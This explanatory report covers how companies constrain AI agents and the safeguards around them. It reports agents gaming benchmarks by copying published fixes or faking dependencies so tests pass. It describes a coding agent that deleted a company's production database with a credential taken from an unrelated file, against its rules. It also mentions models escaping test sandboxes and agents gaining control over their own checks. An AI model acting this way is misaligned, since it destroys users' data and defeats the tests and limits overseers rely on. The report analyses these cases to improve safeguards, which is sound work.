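Claude Code and Codex are harnesses built by the companies that make the models. An agent with only a shell scored within two points of the best system on the full set.

The review also found failures that a pipeline like Agentless could not produce, because its model cannot open a web page or change the computer it runs on. Before Dan and colleagues cut off internet access, a leading model appeared to solve 351 tasks by copying the published solution from GitHub, a site where developers share code. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Some agents that could not download a software component they needed made a fake one outside their patch, and the tests passed. The researchers now apply each patch to a clean copy of the project before testing it, which exposes these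 fakes.

Even a fair test of this kind shows only that the code works in the cases the test covers. A project's maintainers may still reject a patch that is hard to read or does not fit the rest of the code. Newer benchmarks such as FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, therefore grade a change on whether a maintainer would merge it.

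## Agents in use: how much freedom companies leave them

An agent that writes software can run tests to check whether its change works, but companies also use agents for work with no such quick check. An agent that prepares insurance approvals, for instance, may get its first sign of a mistake when a patient's approval comes late. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked the people who build such systems how they make them reliable enough to use, and found that most left the model little freedom.

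### Who answered and what they had built

The researchers interviewed 20 teams and ran a separate online survey, both in 2025. They first interviewed teams they knew at large technology companies, then looked for teams in other industries, regions and sizes of company. Fourteen of the 20 systems were in production and six were pilots with real users. The researchers advertised the survey at two industry events, in an online course at the University of California, Berkeley, and on social media. The main results cover only the 86 of the 306 respondents who had a system in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so many of the results are based on fewer answers.

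Sixteen of the 20 teams used predefined workflows. One healthcare system always looks up the patient's insurance coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides how to do each part but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints. That agent worked in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the live system, and its changes had to pass automatic checks before they took effect.

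In the survey, 68% of the deployed systems ran fewer than ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran fewer than five, based on 60 answers. Pan and colleagues treat these figures as further evidence of fixed workflows, but the number of steps doesn't show whether the system chose them. An agent can freely choose all eight of its steps before it reports back, and a workflow can run for hundreds of steps without a person.

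The teams limited the number of steps because the problems were complex, the model's plans varied from run to run, and long runs took too much time. They preferred workflows because these were easier to control and let an expert check the work at known points. Many had adapted a procedure their company already followed.

The study is good evidence of what builders chose, but it doesn't show that their choices worked best. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, so most could not have compared a workflow with a freer agent on a fixed set of tasks. The sample also leaves out projects that never reached users, which might have shown whether freer designs failed more often. Even in a random sample of 60, the 68% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and this sample was skewed towards the researchers' own contacts. The researchers recommend reading the results as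 evidence of how builders think rather than as fixed estimates of how common each design is.

### Whether runs have become longer

The survey closed in October 2025, and models have improved since. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has later figures for one product, the coding agent Claude Code. These figures measure a turn, which lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or until the user interrupts it.

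In late September 2025, the longest 0.1% of turns each lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, that cutoff was over 45 minutes, though it fell somewhat after the middle of the month. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout, so most use hardly changed while a small number of users gave the agent much longer jobs.

The threshold rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that the rise came not only from better models but also from users learning to trust the agent with larger tasks. Among Anthropic's own staff, who are hardly typical users, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

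Minutes are also an imperfect measure of freedom, because a faster model can take more steps in the same time. By mid-2026, coding tools had added modes for background and scheduled work, which Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists alongside new automatic checks. These modes make longer unattended runs easier, but their existence doesn't show how often people use them. The figures also cover only programmers, so they don't show whether the insurance and customer service systems in the survey have gained freedom.

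### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live database that its customers use. PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage their bookings. Its founder (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*) and Railway, the company that hosted the database (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), both described the event in detail.

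The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor and used Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found that a login credential did not match. It then made four decisions:

1. It tried to fix the mismatch itself instead of asking the user.
2. It chose to do this by deleting a volume, the storage space that holds a database.
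3. It looked for a token, a key that lets a program use an account, and took one from a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to manage web addresses.
4. It sent the deletion request without checking whether the volume belonged to staging or production.

The volume held the production data, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. When asked why it had done this, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the record of the run, so it is weak evidence of what led to the decision. But both companies agree that nobody had asked for a deletion.

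The agent also had written rules. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, writes that it ignored instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. The rule the agent quoted afterwards mentions only Git commands, so deleting a volume through a hosting company's API broke the rule's intent but not its wording. Rules written for a model will often have gaps like this, because their author has to anticipate the dangerous actions.

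Two limits outside the model were missing. First, the token gave access to everything in the account. Crane complains that Railway offered no narrower kind. Abdelwahab replies that it did, but concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Second, the deletion took effect at once. Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but not one made through its programming interface. A Railway employee had already explained this difference in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's support forum about a volume deleted on 13 April.

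PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old backup. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data.

Within a week, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface would also wait 48 hours. The company delayed the deletion of backups as well, and said it would reconsider how it presents the different tokens. Abdelwahab writes that the problem can no longer happen, which is true of the immediate, permanent loss. An agent with the same token could still delete the database, though, and somebody would have to notice and undo the deletion within 48 hours.

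### What each safeguard limits

The incident gives a way to compare the common safeguards, because each limits a different decision.

| Safeguard | What it limits | Effect in the PocketOS case |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Which tools and data the agent can use | A token for web addresses alone could not have deleted the volume |
| Approval by a person | Whether an action goes ahead | Would have worked if the person had noticed that the volume was in production |
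| Step or cost limit | How long the agent continues | None, since one request did the damage |
| Sandbox | Which systems the agent can reach | Would have worked if it contained no token for the live system |
| Delayed deletion | Whether an action is final | Would have left 48 hours to undo it |

Permissions are the most dependable of these limits when they fit the task, because they work even when the model does not recognise danger. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed has an agent that investigates failures in live systems. It can read data and write bug reports, but only engineers can change the systems. Another team gives its agent the same permissions as the person using it. This stops the agent from showing people data they are not allowed to see, but it would not have protected PocketOS, whose founder was allowed to delete the database.

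Narrow permissions also prevent agents from doing some useful work. An agent that can only read cannot fix the problems it finds, so a person has to fix them. A company can avoid some of this loss by requiring approval for certain actions instead of forbidding them.

Approval works best when it is rare. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on its models, Anthropic judged that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A harness that asked for approval only before these calls would interrupt about once every 125 calls. But irreversible calls are hard to identify. If the PocketOS agent really was treating the volume it deleted as a staging volume, it might not have classed the deletion as needing approval. Code that stops every deletion request avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

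Approving every action is harder to sustain. Claude Code asks for approval by default, but new users turn approvals off completely in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. A user who is watching may be able to stop a long repair that goes off course, but could not have interrupted a deletion that took nine seconds.

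Across the agents in the sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones, where the agent had more chances to go wrong. A language model made these estimates by reading the calls, and they may miss checks that happen later in a customer's own system.

In software delivery, companies often leave approval until the end of the process. Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026), in *From Assistance to Agency*, reviewed research prototypes and commercial tools that repair code and the systems for testing and releasing it. The agents could propose changes, but people decided whether to merge them. No agent in the publicly documented systems could change the approval rules or the release policy without a person's consent. Barnes and colleagues warn that this boundary could move gradually. A company might let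 an agent write patches and later let it edit the tests that every patch must pass, which would give the agent control over its own checks even though the company never decided to allow that.

Step and cost limits are useful against loops, such as those of the search agents that kept using a broken tool. But the number of steps is a poor measure of how much harm an agent can do. The PocketOS deletion would have fitted easily within the ten-step limits common in the survey.

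A sandbox lets the agent try things freely but limits where the results can go. Three of the interviewed teams let agents write code or change settings in a sandbox, then check the result before it reaches the live system. This protection depends on the agent staying inside the sandbox, but TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes several cases that summer in which models from leading companies escaped the environments meant to contain them during tests.

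### How well people review an agent's work

Approval and final review both depend on a person noticing the mistake. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of those who answered a question about checking relied on people to judge whether the output was right. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in three studies of 12 people each, all of whom worked at a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and records its plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visited.

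In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could correct it along the way. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. Several participants had doubts about what the agent was doing but decided not to check, and many found the record too long and repetitive to read.

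The researchers then tried three shorter displays of finished runs. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers. With a list of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, they correctly judged 65%. Each display was used with different tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked sensible, and a flowchart shows a sensible plan even when the agent has carried out a step badly.

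The third study used a new display built around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the full record. Each participant judged some runs with this display and some with the ordinary record. Half of the results were wrong. The counts below follow from the percentages and averages in the paper.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
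| Wrong results that participants accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants missed the same number of errors with the new display as without it, and they were more confident about the ones they missed. With so few participants, the time saved could be due to chance, while the rise in confidence is just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. One possible cause is the green check mark that the display put beside each requirement the agent's record described as complete, even if the record was wrong.

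Experts who review work in their own field may do better than these participants did with aquarium prices. But the participants knew they were looking for errors, and many repeated the task in a browser, which few people would do every day. A company that relies on a person to catch mistakes should therefore measure how many that person catches, for example by adding known errors to the work.

Two of the teams in the production study use a language model to reduce how much people have to review. The model scores each answer, an expert reviews the doubtful ones, and people check a random sample of the rest because the model sometimes gives wrong answers high scores.

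### Turning proven routes into fixed code

A company can switch between an agent and a workflow over time. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft that lets an agent work out how to handle a new kind of problem, then gradually replaces the agent with code if the problem keeps recurring. The system handles tens of thousands of incidents a month in a large cloud network.

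A new kind of incident always goes to an agent, which can read data freely but needs a person's approval to change anything. When the agent succeeds, a program turns the record of the run into a template. The program lists the tool calls in order, finds the conditions that determined which branch the agent took, and replaces details such as device names with blanks. Later incidents of the same kind use this template, which can move through three forms.

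| Form | What the model decides | Tokens per run | Share of runs after eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Which steps to take, within set limits | 10,000–50,000 | about 25% |
| Hybrid | How to interpret or classify information at certain steps | 1,000–5,000 | about 30% |
| Fixed code | Nothing | 0 | about 45% |

To become a hybrid, a template needs at least ten successful runs, with the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of them. It must have no safety violations or recent human overrides, and it must pass tests generated from the successful runs. To become fixed code, it needs at least 50 more successful runs in which the model's classifications were at least 99% consistent. A rule must also cover all the inputs seen so far, and a person must review the code.

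The second threshold is much stricter than the first. A route that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row (0.9¹⁰), but only a 0.5% chance of succeeding 50 times in a row. Passing either threshold is little evidence that a route will work in situations that have not come up yet. The workflows that García-Carrasco and colleagues built from a single run had the same weakness, since they fixed details that were different in later requests.

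Over the eight months, the cost of the agent system per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled. Total cost therefore fell by at least about 40%. The change in the mix of runs could account for nearly all of this. If an agent run uses 30,000 tokens and a hybrid run 3,000, the middle of each range, the average falls from 30,000 tokens to

0.25 × 30,000 + 0.30 × 3,000 + 0.45 × 0 = 8,400,

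a drop of 72%. Malik cautions that these are observations of one system at one company, without a controlled comparison. The savings would be smaller where most problems are new.

Conditions can also change after the agent's route has become code. In one case, an update to the network equipment changed the format of a command's output, so the fixed code could no longer read it. The system automatically moved the procedure back to the hybrid form, in which a model could interpret the new format. After a series of successful runs, the procedure became fixed code again.

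The system returns a procedure to the model only when the code stops working, a safety rule is broken or a test fails. If an update changed what a number meant but not the format, the code might keep running without triggering any of these, and take the wrong action every time. Malik argues that each move towards fixed code preserves or improves safety, because people can inspect the code before it runs and it behaves the same way each time. That is true for mistakes caused by the model's variability. But if the procedure itself is wrong, fixed code repeats the mistake on every run, whereas an agent might have noticed that the result looked odd.
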